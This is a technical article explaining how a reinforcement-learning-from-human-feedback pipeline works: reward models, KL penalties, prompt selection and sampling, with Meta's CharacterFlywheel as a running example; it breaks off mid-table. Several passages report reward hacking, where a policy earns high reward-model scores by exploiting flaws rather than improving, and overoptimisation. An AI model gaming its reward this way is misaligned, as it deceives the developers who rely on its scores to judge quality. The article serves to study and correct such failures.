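# Building a full RLHF pipeline, and where its stages can fail

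## The loop and its parts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. A full pipeline repeats this in a loop. In each pass, called a round, developers choose prompts, sample answers, collect judgements, train the scoring model, fine-tune the language model and test it. The next round starts with the newly tuned model.

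RLHF is meant for qualities that people can recognise but no program can check. A prompt is the input a model must answer, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and a completion is one answer that a model writes to it. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, compares two completions for the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old". One describes how the Apollo programme "culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969". The other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Almost anyone can see that the second suits a six-year-old better, but it is much harder to write a program that can make that judgement for this prompt and all the others that users send.

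*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is aimed at tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it or write it down as a formula. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise expected human feedback to be worthwhile where people's intuitions are complex, easy to elicit and hard to formalise. Human feedback is unnecessary when an answer can be checked directly, as with a sum, and it is of little use when people cannot tell which answer is better.

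### Before the loop starts

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result, a base model, continues text and does little else. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush and went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

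Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to give those answers higher probability. The model learns to answer and then stop. The result is called the starting model. Preference training begins from it, and developers usually measure how far later training has moved the model from it. From here on, the language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Here it means a rule that assigns a probability to every possible completion of a prompt.

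### One prompt through one round

The first stage selects prompts from a log of user requests, or from prompts that hired people have written, and passes them to the next stage. Suppose the moon-landing prompt is in the log and is selected.

Sampling takes in the prompt and the current policy. The policy draws each completion from a set of probabilities, so running it twice can give two different completions, here A (the Apollo one) and B (the rocket one). Completions are on-policy if they come from the current policy and off-policy if they come from an older version or another model. The stage outputs the prompt and its completions, without rating them.

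A rater, a person hired to judge completions under written guidelines, reads both completions and picks B. The prompt, the two completions and the label "B is better" make one preference pair. An AI judge, a language model that labels or scores completions in place of a person, can do the same job. Ranking several completions at once gives more pairs for the time spent reading. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters each ranked four to nine completions per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

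The pairs go to the reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to give any completion a score. (Some papers call it a preference model.) It is usually a language model itself, altered to put out one number instead of text. Training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers B to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

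Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Only the difference between scores matters. If the reward model gives B 1.5 and A 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater picks B is σ(1), about 73%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked B, the loss is about 0.31; if the scores were reversed, it would be about 1.31. Over many thousands of pairs, lowering this loss raises the scores of the kinds of completions raters pick. The trained reward model can then score completions no rater has seen, which the next stage depends on.

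Fine-tuning takes in the policy, the reward model and a set of prompts that need no labels. The policy writes a new completion, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards completions that scored well. One score covers the whole completion; no part of it says which sentence earned the score. Developers usually add a charge for moving away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

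average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

with y standing for a completion. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model. It is the average, over completions that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for a completion minus the logarithm of the starting model's. The number β sets the price. With β at 0.1, a completion that scores 1.8 but sits 5 nats away from the starting model counts as 1.3. The charge is there because the reward model's scores are only dependable for completions like those it has learned from, and enough pressure on the score leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

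In testing, the developer compares the new policy with the old one, using people, other models or live traffic. If the new policy passes, the developer releases it, users send it new prompts, and the next round samples its completions.

### Where the loop came from

Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. They trained agents by showing people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent trained on the predicted reward, the system sent pairs of the agent's recent clips to a person, and the reward network trained on all the comparisons so far. They ran these as a loop because labels that arrived during training kept the agent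 from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI established the standard form of RLHF for language models with InstructGPT, and most later work copied or reacted to their recipe. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3 used about 13,000 prompts, reward model training 33,000, and reinforcement learning 31,000. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the last two steps, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, "can be iterated continuously", but they did little of this themselves, since most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from models trained with reinforcement learning.

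Bai and colleagues at Anthropic closed the loop by retraining the reward model and the policy roughly once a week, for about five weeks, and giving the raters the new policies each time. The raters chatted with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. This phase produced 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness, against 96,000 from the earlier, fixed models, and raters preferred the resulting models.

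### The loop in late 2026

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and in 2022 it consisted more or less of this loop. It now includes other methods. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November, Lambert (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the three methods of optimisation. In the third, a program checks the result by comparing a final answer in mathematics or running the tests on a piece of code, so there is no reward model to exploit. Lambert also shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, in which pretraining falls from 67% of their computing to 7% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, and post-training rises from 5% to 55%.

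Much of that growth has gone to tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, relied mainly on large-scale training with verifiable rewards. It used preference reward models only in the last stage, alongside more reasoning problems. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one model. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the merging step, the final model writes its own completions and learns to match the relevant specialist on them. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each draw on more than ten specialists.

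The companies with the strongest models don't publish their training recipes, so estimates of how much human preference data they still use are partly guesswork. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast, Lambert guessed that they still use some, that synthetic data plays a much bigger part, and that reward models remain in use but aren't the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers, a researcher who had worked on the same open models as Lambert, was less sure that the shift was based on evidence. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super kept a traditional RLHF stage and gained a great deal from it, which made Timbers suspect that other developers had dropped some things because of fashion.

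The need that RLHF met still exists. *RLBFF* (2025) says that human preferences cover a wide range of qualities but usually come without explicit criteria, which makes them hard to interpret and easy to game, while verifiable rewards are precise but cover only correctness. Lambert reports heavy use of language models as graders for tasks that no program can check. A program still can't verify these graders' judgements, and they can favour the wrong answer just as a reward model can.

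### A running example: CharacterFlywheel

Few companies have described a preference loop that ran for many rounds and whose models reached live users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which Meta published in March 2026, follows a social chat model through 15 versions. The model is used in a product that lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it, the last in March 2025.

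Each round starts with conversations from the latest released model. The team filters them for safety and privacy and draws a varied sample. Raters then rank alternative replies by how engaging they are, flag faults such as needless refusals, and rewrite bad replies. The team trains reward models on the rankings, and also trains user-signal models to predict how real users will react, such as by giving a thumbs-up or sending another message within ten minutes. The chat model, built on Llama 3.1 70B, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then a short stage of training directly on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning. Candidates that pass the offline tests are tried on real users in a seven-day experiment, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old.

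The goal is engagement, measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days in the test week on which a user engaged at all, averaged over users. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once, so it can rise because light users left, even if nobody chatted more. The largest gains over the model then in service were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight post-launch versions as improvements on both measures, but by their figures both rose in only six. Version 8 had a small dip in breadth, well within the margin of error, and version 12 lost depth.

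A person may keep talking to a character because the conversation is fun, because it helps, or because they are lonely and find it hard to stop, and these engagement measures don't distinguish between the three. Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on entertainment, social connections and well-being. They track safety violations, refusals and whether characters follow their instructions, but they don't measure whether people were better off for the time they spent. When a version of CharacterFlywheel "improves", the evidence therefore shows only that it has become more engaging.

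### Four things that can come apart

A preference pipeline starts with a goal. People's judgements stand in for that goal, a reward model's score stands in for those judgements, and the policy's behaviour follows from the score.

| | InstructGPT | CharacterFlywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Answers that serve the user's intention | Engagement breadth and depth |
| People's judgements | Contractors' rankings of completions | Raters' rankings of replies by how engaging they are, plus users' reactions |
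| Reward model's score | One number from a 6-billion-parameter model | Scores from preference models, with user-signal models as an aid |
| Policy's behaviour | What the model writes for OpenAI's customers | What the characters write to people on Meta's apps |

Most failures in the loop are a gap between two of these. For example, the raters' judgements may not match the goal. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful", but the raters still often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. The company's own researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of comparisons. For InstructGPT, the gap also arose because the raters had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted.

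A reward model's scores can fail to match human judgements. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on about 72% of the time, and those of new raters about 70% of the time. The raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a good part of the shortfall was disagreement among people, which no reward model could have removed.

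Behaviour can also change in ways the score does not measure. Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The preference reward did little to preserve these abilities, so the team mixed ordinary pretraining text back into training to limit the decline.

The remedy depends on which gap a developer is looking at. More labels from the same raters will usually bring the reward model's scores closer to those raters' judgements. But if the raters prefer answers with dead links, the same labels will train the reward model to give those answers high scores.

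## Choosing and generating prompts

In each round, raters judge completions only for the prompts they receive, and the policy is trained only on its own set of prompts. If a topic is missing from both sets, neither the reward model nor the policy will learn much about it from that round.

### Three sets of prompts

A pipeline needs prompts for labelling, for policy training and for testing. The labelling prompts determine which situations the reward model has labels for.

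The prompts used for labelling and for policy training should be of the same kinds, since a reward model's scores are unreliable on kinds of prompt it has no labels for. For Seed1.5-VL, a 2025 model that handles images as well as text, ByteDance drew the policy-training prompts from the preference data and tried to keep the same mix of tasks.

Test prompts have to stay out of both sets. A policy can improve on prompts it was trained on without improving on new ones, and training on similar prompts is enough to distort a test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned one model several times, changing only the share of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models' answers. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 500 held-out Arena prompts. With the largest share it won 49.9%, but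 the gain didn't carry over to a broader test. A test set from the same log as the training prompts can therefore show progress for that log's users, but a developer needs prompts from another source to measure progress for anyone else.

Keeping training and test prompts separate takes some work. Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's prompts by customer, because a random split could have put near-copies of one customer's request in both sets. When the test is a public benchmark, developers search the training prompts for overlaps with it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) starts with 12,999 prompts and removes 27 that matched two writing benchmarks.

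Searching for shared wording misses some overlaps between training data and tests. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) screened the fine-tuning data for an open Amazon recipe. They searched for shared eight-word phrases and found 26 overlaps with a group of mathematics and knowledge tests. They then searched by embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and found 42 more after checking the candidates manually. They run the same screen on each set of policy-training prompts.

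### Where prompts come from

A new project may have no useful log of user prompts. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, people seldom sent instructions to GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write the first prompts. For some prompts, the contractors made up any task they liked. For others, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples. They based a third kind on what people on the waiting list for OpenAI's service had said they wanted to do. Another worker first rewrote those applications as vague descriptions to protect the applicants' privacy.

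Real users gave instructions to the first model trained on these prompts, and their logged instructions soon became the main source of prompts for the later stages. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 20% of those for labelling and none of those for policy training. The logged prompts came from a web page where users repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The team left out prompts from customers who had built the model into their own products, because it was harder to get their informed consent.

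The requests in usage logs can differ greatly from what researchers would guess people want. About 46% of the logged labelling prompts were requests to generate text, and only 3.5% were classification tasks. Public research datasets lean towards classification and question answering, which are easy to mark automatically. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0. They compared these models with InstructGPT's supervised baseline, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts. Raters preferred the FLAN model to the baseline only 30% of the time, and the T0 model 27% of the time. The example answers also differed, so the prompts can't account for the whole gap.

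Developers without users of their own can use WildChat, a public corpus of real conversations with chatbots. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open recipe, takes many of its chat prompts from WildChat. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), about 30,000 of Olmo 3's roughly 150,000 preference pairs came from it.

Prompts from real logs still need filtering. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that WildChat contains large sets of near-identical prompts, sent by automated tools for jobs such as image generation and data labelling. It groups prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) finds that a random sample of WildChat users isn't necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, partly because many users talk only about coding. WildChat's advantage is its size, which lets a developer select a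 more diverse subset.

Model-written prompts are inexpensive and can fill gaps on demand, but they often don't read like messages from users. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares 998 real WildChat messages with a strong model's attempts to reconstruct them. An AI judge rated how much each message resembled one from a user, giving the real messages an average of 4.07 and the model's versions 2.94. Real messages scored higher on brevity and informality, and the widest gap was in "information pacing", roughly how a user spreads details over a conversation. Because the judge is also a language model, the direction of the gap matters more than its exact size.

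*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also finds a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Combining two simulators with complementary habits came closer to real users than using either alone, so developers who need synthetic prompts have some reason to use more than one generator.

A cheaper option is to reuse public prompts, as *Rufus-Air* did in September 2026. Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets for their RLHF stage and chose the oldest, HH-RLHF, which comes from Bai and colleagues' 2022 work at Anthropic. They discarded its labels and answers, kept the prompts, and used an open reward model to score their own policy's responses.

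A more varied set, HelpSteer3, did worse in trial runs. The reward model had trouble scoring completions to its more complex instructions, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. The full HH-RLHF set also caused damage, mostly to coding and instruction following, until the team dropped entries whose recorded answers were missing, empty or otherwise broken, which left 75,815 of the 112,052 prompts. Chang and colleagues give no figures for these trial runs, but their account suggests that a prompt is useful for policy training only if the reward model can judge the answers to it.

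### From a traffic log to a training set

Unlike a new project, CharacterFlywheel had millions of user conversations, far more than the team could use. Nie and colleagues cut them down in three steps.

First, filters remove conversations that break safety rules or contain personally identifying information. Next, a small language model turns each remaining prompt into an embedding. The system groups the embeddings into clusters and prunes prompts that lie close together, so that near-identical prompts, such as common greetings, don't fill the prompt set.

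This pruning also removes information about how common each request is. The last step restores some of it by sampling prompts to match either the original traffic or the team's own targets. At least 10% of the sample must be first turns, because the opening reply shapes a user's first impression. No character may account for more than 3% of the sample. The team also balances language, region, user purpose, conversation length, and prompt quality and difficulty.

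Under the 3% limit, a character with a fifth of all traffic would lose most of its weight in training. That helps the policy play less popular characters, but the training set no longer matches what the average user does. Nie and colleagues want the sample both to represent traffic and to steer the model towards their goals, and a quota like this makes the sample somewhat less representative in order to steer the model.

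### Which prompts are worth training on

Even after cleaning, a developer usually has more prompts than training can use. Developers disagree about whether to choose prompts whose completions get low reward scores, prompts whose completions vary widely in score, or the most diverse set of prompts.

The best-documented case for choosing prompts with low scores comes from *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025). The researchers first added five million new prompts to an existing million, but the policy didn't improve. Their reward model compared each completion with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning equally good. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the high-scoring completions and found that many were worse than the references and had scored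 highly by exploiting flaws in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking.

Pre-PPO keeps only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and adds them to the original million prompts. Scores run higher in some domains than in others, so the method normalises them within each domain first. On the larger of two models, Pre-PPO alone raised the overall test score from 34.0 to 35.1. On the smaller model, the gain appeared only after 2,000 training steps, when the baseline levelled off and the Pre-PPO run kept improving. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made the results worse. The ablations don't include a random 10% of the new prompts, so they can't separate the benefit of low scores from the benefit of adding fewer prompts.

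Nie and colleagues at Meta tried a similar idea, choosing the prompts with the lowest average scores. Roleplay and romantic conversations then made up four times their proper share of the training set. Long conversations got systematically lower scores, whether or not they were hard to answer.

The Bradley–Terry model explains how this can happen, since it uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt x, adding it to every score for x leaves the training loss unchanged:

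(r(x, B) + c(x)) − (r(x, A) + c(x)) = r(x, B) − r(x, A)

Training therefore doesn't determine whether one prompt's scores are higher than another's. The average score for a prompt includes c(x), but the variance doesn't, because subtracting the average cancels c(x). Suppose four completions in a long roleplay score −2.1, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.9, while four completions for the moon-landing prompt score −0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. Selecting the prompt with the lower average picks the roleplay (−2.0 against 0.6), even though the reward model gives its completions nearly equal scores. The moon-landing prompt has the higher variance (0.8 against 0.005), so selecting for high variance picks it instead.

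Nie and colleagues came to favour high variance, arguing that answers to a difficult prompt differ more in quality. In describing the training stage, they still list low scores as another reason to select a prompt. High variance also helps because several current algorithms compare each completion's score with the average for the same prompt, so if all the scores are equal, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

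The *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the simplest version of this rule, in which a prompt is kept only if its sampled completions, four by default, receive at least two different rewards. This works when completions are rewarded for matching the correct answer. But a preference reward model gives almost every completion a slightly different score, so nearly every prompt would pass.

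For Seed1.5-VL, ByteDance instead set a threshold and dropped a prompt if its best completion scored too little above the average. This differs slightly from dropping prompts with low variance, because it favours prompts on which the policy sometimes does unusually well. For example, scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3 have the same variance as 1, 1, 1 and −3, but the best completion is 3 above the average in the first set and only 1 above it in the second.

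For tasks with checkable answers, choosing prompts by reward variance is equivalent to choosing them by medium difficulty. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and zero when the policy always or never succeeds. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) favour problems of medium difficulty and also spread each batch over different kinds of problem. Their method trained up to twice as fast as uniform sampling. This is weak evidence about RLHF, though, because a pass-or-fail result is a much cleaner signal than a preference score.

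ByteDance and Meta may disagree partly because their reward models differ. Shen and colleagues scored completions against a reference answer to the same prompt, which gives the score a fixed meaning that an ordinary Bradley–Terry score lacks. Normalising by domain would also have removed some of the skew Meta ran into.

The two selection rules still differ on open-ended prompts. Shen and colleagues found that in creative writing and roleplay, where no correct answer exists, their reward model gave clearly different scores only to completions whose wording differed a lot. They believe that learning such coarse differences early makes it harder for the policy to learn fine ones, and Pre-PPO left those prompts out, whereas selecting for high variance would tend to keep them. Neither company reports comparing low-scoring and high-variance prompts by training the same model on each, so which rule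 is better for a chat model is still open.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, argue for selecting training examples for coverage rather than difficulty. They fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on subsets of three question-answering datasets, and found that five methods of picking difficult examples often did no better than random selection. To measure coverage, they clustered the examples by embedding and compared each subset's distribution over the clusters with that of the full data. The more the two distributions differed, the less accurate the model trained on the subset tended to be, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

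They then tried picking one example from each cluster. On a varied mixture of 50,000 examples, training on 5% of the data chosen this way gave a score of 62.6 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 62.2 for the full mixture. On HumanEval, a programming test, 5% chosen this way scored lower than a random 5% (31.8 against 36.5), but the method beat random selection from 10% upwards.

Only part of this carries over to RLHF. Pandia and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, where the answers are fixed in advance and no reward model scores them. Their measures of difficulty, such as how low a probability the model assigns to the reference answer, are not reward scores. The study also leaves open whether better coverage caused the higher accuracy. But in RLHF too, a strict cut by any score can quietly narrow the range of prompts, as happened at Meta with roleplay.

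A developer can select prompts for both coverage and spread. For Seed1.5-VL, ByteDance labelled each prompt by the ability it requires, balanced the categories, and then removed prompts with little spread. This order looks sensible on present evidence because the removal starts from a balanced set, but a developer should still check the mix of topics afterwards.

### Habits that come in with old conversations

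A prompt in a chat product contains the whole conversation so far, including a model's earlier replies. In CharacterFlywheel's reinforcement learning, this history is fixed and the policy writes only the next reply. If the history comes from an old log, the policy is continuing a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies.

Nie and colleagues trained the same starting checkpoint twice, once on prompts from the latest model's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions. In a test on live users, the newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. They argue that training works best on situations similar to those the current policy encounters. But the older prompts also came from an earlier period, when users may have been talking about other things, and a single experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, the result is a strong reason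 to refresh the prompts each round, just as developers refresh a stale reward model.

Old conversations used as prompts can also pass their style on to the policy. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so no completion could earn a higher score for the emojis themselves. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They concluded that the policy was copying earlier turns, and that cleaning up the reward model's input is not enough to prevent this.

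The experiment rules out a direct reward for emojis. The model could plausibly have copied them from the conversation histories, since language models readily continue in the style of earlier text, but copying alone doesn't explain why emoji use kept rising during training. The reward model may have given higher scores to an excited tone, which tends to come with emojis. Repeating the training with emojis removed from the conversation histories would help distinguish these explanations, but Nie and colleagues don't report such a run.

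A program now removes overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from the reinforcement learning prompts and the supervised fine-tuning data, and repairs broken formatting. Repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%, but both kinds of data were cleaned at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the prompts.

### Failures and their signs

An overall score seldom reveals missing topics, because a neglected group of users is usually a small part of the test as well. Developers can find these gaps by breaking results down by language, subject and conversation length. For example, CharacterFlywheel's characters often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The failure rate on a set of hard cases was 75%, and it fell to 1.5% after the team built training examples from failures in live traffic and collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model's bias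 towards English.

Developers can find duplicates by counting shared openings and checking how much of the data comes from one user, character or tool. Ouyang and colleagues kept at most 200 prompts per user for this reason. A person needs to check matches before anyone deletes them. In *Rufus-Air*, 11,874 apparent overlaps with a programming benchmark were standard testing code common to many unrelated projects.

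A sign of inherited style is a habit that grows during training even though the reward model can't be rewarding it directly. Nie and colleagues count features such as emojis, lists and stock phrases in the model's output after each training stage. Comparing these counts with those for the conversation histories shows whether the habit was already in the prompts.

Unrealistic synthetic prompts tend to be long and tidy and to state everything the model needs in the first message. A policy trained only on these prompts gets little practice in asking what a vague request means. The problem shows up when the policy does well on synthetic tests but disappoints real users. A developer can catch it earlier by mixing real and synthetic prompts and checking how easily a person or an AI judge can tell them apart.

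## Sampling the completions to be compared

For each prompt in the labelling set, a developer chooses which completions the rater will see. A label records only which of two completions the rater preferred, so the reward model can learn only about differences between them. Those differences depend on which models write the completions, how many they write, the sampling temperature, and which pairs the developer sends for labelling.

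### Which models write them

Developers usually sample completions from the current policy because these contain the mistakes that training needs to correct. If the policy tends to explain the moon landing in words too hard for a six-year-old, comparing two of its own attempts can expose the problem, while comparing two answers from a model without this habit can't. Completions from the current policy, called on-policy completions, also resemble the ones the reward model will score during fine-tuning. Lambert notes that developers use "on-policy" loosely for preference data, to include completions from closely related models, and that the need for on-policy data is not well documented.

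The drawback is that the policy may not yet be able to write a good answer to some prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a good answer never appears in the pairs, a DPO update leaves its probability unchanged. This doesn't hold exactly for a real language model, because training on one completion also shifts the probabilities of others, but the labels still give no information favouring the missing answer. In the paper's experiments, raising the quality of the preferred answers consistently improved the policy, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference.

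A pool of completions from several models can supply those better answers. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared the two sources using DPO and 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose answers come from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4. A reward model chose the winner in each pair. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on-policy pairs gave higher win rates against GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 points respectively. Off-policy pairs did better by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations.

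Training on an even mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs gave an overall win rate of 29.4%, against 27.3% for on-policy pairs alone and 27.9% for off-policy pairs alone. Keeping only the best 40% of the off-policy pairs before mixing helped further. A mixed pool is therefore a reasonable default, provided the off-policy answers are good. But a model labelled the pairs and another model judged the results, so the findings on creative writing may not hold for human raters.

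CharacterFlywheel also mixes its sources. Nie and colleagues produce alternative replies either by sampling from a model in a fixed pool or by using expert-designed prompts to have a model rewrite a reply. The algorithm in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) pairs an answer from the previous policy with one from the current policy, so each label also gives some evidence of whether the last update helped.

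### How many completions, and how varied

Temperature controls how random sampling is. At temperature T, the policy raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 makes them 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 makes them 67% and 33%. Near zero, the policy writes almost the same completion every time, which leaves too little difference for a useful comparison.

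Sampling at a higher temperature makes completions more varied but worse. Li and Khashabi sampled four completions per prompt at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The average reward fell from −9.4 at temperature 1 to −10.6 at 2 and −10.8 at 3, and the trained policy's win rate fell from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the model for a different answer each time lowered the win rate further, to 21.4%, which is below the model's 24.4% before training. The even mixture of on-policy and off-policy completions had an average reward of −3.4, so in this case other models were a better source of variety than a higher temperature.

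Developers often sample only a few completions per prompt. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese open models, describes sampling four completions at a temperature of 1.0 and pairing the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which five samples were enough for significant gains.

Sampling more answers per prompt should raise the quality of the best one, but pairing it with the worst can keep the policy from benefiting. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that best-against-worst pairs didn't reliably improve the policy and sometimes made it worse. They also tried 21 ways of pairing answers from different points in each prompt's range of scores. Training generally worked best when the rejected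 answer scored about two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing that answer with one two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than best against worst. The best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss, which suggests that the policy was overfitting to differences that were too easy to spot.

Their practical recipe takes the best of all the samples and the worst of five random ones. The worst of five is a loose substitute, since in a normal distribution it lies on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The recipe still let the policy benefit from more samples, up to a point.

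New prompts may help more than extra pairs from the same prompts. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a small test on writing sonnets in which 325 pairs built on 65 prompts gave no gain over the starting model, while 65 pairs on prompts the model hadn't trained on gave a slight gain. The differences are tiny, so this is weak evidence.

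### What one comparison can teach

Statisticians measure how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. Here the unknown is the gap d between two scores, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a rater picks B as p = σ(d). When the rater picks B, the logarithm of the label's probability changes with d at a rate of 1 − p. When the rater picks A, the rate is −p. The information is the average of the squared rates:

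p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A label on an even pair gives 0.25 units of information about the gap in reward between the two completions, and a label on a pair that raters would split 90/10 gives 0.09. It therefore takes almost three labels on 90/10 pairs to match one label on an even pair. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

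However, a reward model has to learn a rule that works for all completions, and the gap in one pair matters only as evidence about that rule. Suppose the score is a weight times a single feature, such as how simple the words are. The information about the weight is then p(1 − p) multiplied by the square of the difference in that feature. With a true weight of 1, the figures are:

| Difference in simplicity | Chance that the rater picks the simpler answer | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
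|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

Raters would split evenly on two identical completions, but the reward model would learn nothing from the comparison. In this example, the most useful pair is one that raters would split about 92/8. Real reward models use many features, so two completions can differ greatly and still have similar scores, perhaps because one is simpler and the other more accurate. Such a pair is especially informative because it combines an uncertain outcome with a large difference between the completions.

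Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight selection rules on completions from models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using gold reward models instead of raters. Rules that accounted for both parts of the formula produced better reward models and more stable results than picking the closest scores.

The formula assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, but real raters may stop reading carefully when two answers look equally good. If they flip a coin on half of the even pairs, the information about the gap falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, which is less than a carefully read 90/10 pair provides. If they pick the longer answer instead, they introduce a systematic error that more labels won't remove.

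The formula also doesn't measure whether the answers are any good. Two equally bad explanations of the moon landing make an even pair, but the label can only help the reward model rank bad explanations. Such a pair contains no example of a good answer, although Lambert points out that a model can still learn from well-labelled pairs in which both answers are wrong, since one may be less wrong than the other.

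### Choosing pairs on a limited budget

The best pairs for training a reward model aren't always the best for training a policy directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 open models, used different rules to select pairs of answers, and had an AI judge label most of the chosen pairs. It then used each rule's dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains over the same starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

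| How the rule chooses a pair | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
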